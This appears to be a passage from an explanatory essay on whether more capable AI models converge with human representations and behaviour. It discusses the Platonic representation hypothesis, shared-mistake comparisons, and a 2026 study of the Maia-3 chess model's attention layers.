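The network without a clock played too well in time trouble because the time limit that causes people's mistakes there didn't apply to it. This suggests that a system will tend to become less human-like wherever people's behaviour depends on haste, fatigue or forgetting and its own doesn't. But Dziwniel and Lu removed most of the difference by giving the network the clock and examples of how people play when time runs short. The gap is therefore likely when a system is trained for performance alone, but ability doesn't make it unavoidable.

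### Do capable models converge?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which seems to contradict the claim of growing strangeness. It holds that as AI models become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. Huh and colleagues argue that this happens because all the models learn from data about the same world, and because fewer ways of representing the world will work when a model must do more tasks well.

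Huh and colleagues tested this by comparing which items different models place closest together. For example, if two models are given the same thousand items, and four of the ten items closest to a photograph of a dog are the same in both models, the overlap for that photograph is 0.4. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the overlap reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether that should count as high.

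If the hypothesis is right, models might also converge with people, who learn from the same world. That is an additional assumption, because models could become more like one another without becoming more like us. For example, the two neural networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared shared far more mistakes with each other than the standard network shared with people. In Athreya and Malladi's odd-one-out tests, one encoder was closer to people when the task was about objects, and another when it was about colours.

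*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes what happens inside the chess model Maia-3 when only the skill setting changes. At higher settings, later layers play a larger part. The paper notes a resemblance to human players, who plan further ahead as they gain expertise. The resemblance is loose, because a later layer doesn't correspond to a move further into the future. Maia-3 also learned from human games, so an engine that had learned only by playing itself would better test whether skill alone leads to human ways of thinking.

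A system's representations could converge with people's while its behavior becomes less human-like. For example, a model might group dogs, wolves and vans much as people do, yet make fewer mistakes than a tired person sorting a thousand photographs in an hour.
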